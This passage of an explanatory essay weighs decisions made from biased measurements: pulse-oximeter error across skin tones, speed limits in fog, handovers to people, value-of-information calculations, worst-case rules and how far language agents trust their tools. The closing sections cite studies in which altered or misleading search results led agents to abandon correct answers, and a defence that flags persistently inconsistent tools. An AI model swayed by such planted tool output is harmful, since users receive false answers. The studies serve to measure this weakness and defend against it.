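88 + 1.16 + 1.46 × 4.48 = 95.7%.

If the hospital doesn't know patients' skin tone, it could set the alarm threshold at 95.7% for everyone. Benner and colleagues model oximeter readings as normally distributed with a mean of 97.5% and a standard deviation of 3.9 points. In that model, about 18% of readings are below 94% and 32% are below 95.7%, so raising the threshold from 94% to 95.7% would produce about three-quarters more alarms. If both groups' readings follow that distribution, about one in ten of the extra alarms for Black patients would be real, compared with about one in twenty for White patients.

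The right gap between thresholds depends on the device and on what counts as enough oxygen. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study by Jubran and Tobin in which targets of 92% for White patients and 95% for Black patients reliably indicated adequate oxygen, a gap of 3 points rather than 1.7.

A higher target also gives patients more oxygen, and too much can be harmful. *Peripheral oxygen saturation levels as a guide to avoid hyperoxia* found that when ambulance crews adjusted oxygen according to SpO2, a significant share of patients had too much in their blood without anyone noticing. Kevin Seitz, a researcher quoted by Vanderbilt Health, considered a higher target for patients with more pigmented skin, but cautioned that the oximeter might be less accurate in both directions. In his team's results, reported in Vanderbilt University Medical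 Center's *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022), Black patients with readings of 92% to 96% were more likely than White patients to have too little oxygen and also more likely to have too much, so a higher target would help some of these patients and harm others.

*Oxygen saturation targets for adults with acute hypoxemia* explains how researchers balanced these risks for a trial in Kenya, Malawi and Rwanda, where they also needed to conserve oxygen. They provisionally chose a target of 90% to 94% for all patients and used oximeters with better evidence of accuracy across skin tones. They noted that hospitals with less-studied or poorly performing devices may want a higher target.

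### Slowing down

A car in fog can make its sensors' errors less dangerous by driving more slowly. If it travels at v metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

v × 1 + v² / (2 × 6).

With 50 metres of visibility, a car travelling faster than about 19 metres per second (43 mph) can't stop in time for a stationary obstacle that appears at the limit of its view.

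To use this rule, the car needs an accurate estimate of how far it can see. If it estimates 100 metres, the rule allows 29 metres per second. If it drives at that speed but can see only 50 metres, it will travel 29 metres before it starts to brake, and it will hit the obstacle at about 24 metres per second, or 55 mph.

In fog, a car with a detailed map could estimate how far it can see by checking how far away it detects signs on the map. This would still overestimate how far away it can see a pedestrian in dark clothing, who is harder to detect than a reflective sign. Slowing down also has a risk, since a driver behind may not see the slow car.

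### Handing over to a person

At 29 metres per second with 50 metres of visibility, an obstacle comes into view 1.7 seconds before impact, which is too late to hand over to a driver. In a driving-simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, people took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent request. The car therefore has to request a handover when visibility worsens, before any obstacle appears, and slow down while it waits. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to give an unresponsive driver at least 10 seconds before it begins an automatic stop, except in an emergency. By contrast, some of the warnings in the Tesla crashes came immediately before impact.

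Handing over to a person helps only if that person can find out something the agent can't. A nurse can request a blood test, but a driver in thick fog may see no further than the car's camera.

People also tend to trust automated readings too much. An aid that is usually right gives them little reason to keep checking, and a precise number doesn't show how uncertain it is. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students whose aid failed to announce those events responded correctly to 59%, although the gauges still showed them.

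A handover should therefore include the reason for doubt and a way to check it. A nurse who is told only "oxygen 94%" is likely to trust it, so the agent should add, "but this device often reads high in dark skin, so consider a blood test." Yang and colleagues found that language agents rarely provide such warnings.

### When another measurement is worth its cost

In decision theory, the value of the information from a measurement is the expected loss from the best action without the measurement, minus the expected loss from the best action with it. The agent should take the measurement if this value exceeds the loss caused by measuring.

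Suppose that leaving a patient with low oxygen untreated costs 100 units of harm, giving oxygen needlessly costs 10, and a blood test that is always right costs 5. If the patient's risk of low oxygen is p, the expected costs are

no oxygen: 100 × p

oxygen: 10 × (1 - p).

Without a test, the agent should give oxygen if the risk p is above about 9%. For a White patient with a reading of 94% and a 7% risk, it should withhold oxygen, with an expected loss of 7. For a Black patient with a 14% risk, it should give oxygen, with an expected loss of 8.6. A test removes these losses but adds a loss of 5, so the agent should order one for both patients. With these numbers, a test is worthwhile whenever the risk is between 5% and 50%. Outside that range, it is too unlikely to change the decision.

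A second reading from the same oximeter is worth much less than a blood test, because it contains the same bias. Information about the situation can also be valuable. If no blood test is available and the agent doesn't know patients' skin tone, it will treat everyone in an evenly mixed group as having a 10.5% risk and give them all oxygen, with an average loss of 8.95 units. If it knew each patient's risk, the average loss would be 7.8 units, so finding out is worth up to 1.15 units per patient.

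An agent could also try to predict which readings are wrong and order tests only for those patients. The model in *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* was meant for this. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.73 on data from the same source as its training data but only 0.56 on data from another hospital. It reached 0.70 there only after the researchers updated it with that hospital's earlier records. A hospital would therefore need results from its own blood tests before the model could help it decide whom to test.

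### When the agent knows only the limits of the bias

To calculate an action's expected loss, the agent needs to know how likely each possible bias is, which it can't learn from the readings alone. A worst-case rule needs only the limits of the bias. For each action, the agent finds the highest expected loss that any bias within those limits could produce, then chooses the action for which that figure is lowest.

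The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose an oximeter shows 94%, no blood test is available, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the bias is between 0 and +3 points. The risk of low oxygen is 6.7% with no bias and 22.7% with a bias of +3. The table uses the same costs as before, and its average assumes a 90% chance of no bias and a 10% chance of a bias of +3.

| Action | Cost if no bias | Cost if bias is +3 | Average cost | Worst cost |
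|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oxygen | 6.7 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 22.7 |
| Oxygen | 9.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 |

An agent that minimises the average loss gives no oxygen, while one that uses the worst-case rule gives oxygen. Both would give oxygen if the chance of the large bias were above about 15%. Whether they disagree depends on a probability the agent may have had to guess, and this is the main argument for the worst-case rule.

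The worst-case rule is equally sensitive to the limits. If a car knows only that its visibility is between 20 and 50 metres, it must drive as if it were 20, at about 11 metres per second. If the lower limit is zero, it can't drive at all. The rule makes most sense when good evidence supports the limits and the worst outcome is far worse than the downsides of caution, as when fog may hide a pedestrian. For a routine, reversible choice, it can make an agent take a burdensome precaution every time to avoid a rare and minor loss.

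### The cost of too much distrust

An agent that rejects a good tool loses the tool's benefit. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss by running the same agents with correct tool results, with misleading ones and with none. The scores are out of 100. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows the share of tasks on which results must be misleading before an agent would do better without the tool.

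| Model and task | Correct results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing several facts | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4o, the same type of question | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking factual claims | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

GPT-4o should abandon an unreliable search tool much sooner than Qwen2.5-7B, because it can answer more of the questions by itself. The point at which each model does better without the tool won't apply directly to newer agents, since both models are older, or to occasional errors, since the misleading results continued throughout each task.

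A single bad result is a poor reason to abandon a tool. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when its early search results were misleading but it could get correct ones later, compared with 22.3 when it had no results. Prompts urging scepticism helped only modestly. Methods that checked a result by searching again often left the agent relying on its own answer, which helped only if that answer was right.

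*Trust No Tool (2026)* describes a defence that distinguishes one odd response from a persistent problem. It flags a tool as persistently inconsistent only after at least two mismatches and at least two cases in which the tool returned a different object than expected. Waiting for a second mismatch makes the defence less likely to flag a good tool. If a good tool has a 5% chance of a mismatch on each call, it has a 40% chance of at least one mismatch in ten calls, but only a 9% chance of two or more. However, waiting also gives a bad tool at least one more chance to do harm, and a tool with a steady bias may never produce a mismatch.

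How much an agent should trust a tool also depends on the agent's own knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. That is sensible, since a model's knowledge of recent events may be out of date. But the models still trusted search too much on facts that never change. Without a search tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

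More capable models don't necessarily judge tools better. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave language agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents accepted almost all of its output, and stronger agents accepted even more of it. The stronger agents also gave up more, because they had better alternatives of their own. The paper concludes that developers need to build in rules for when an agent should use such a tool, rather than expect good judgement to emerge as models improve.
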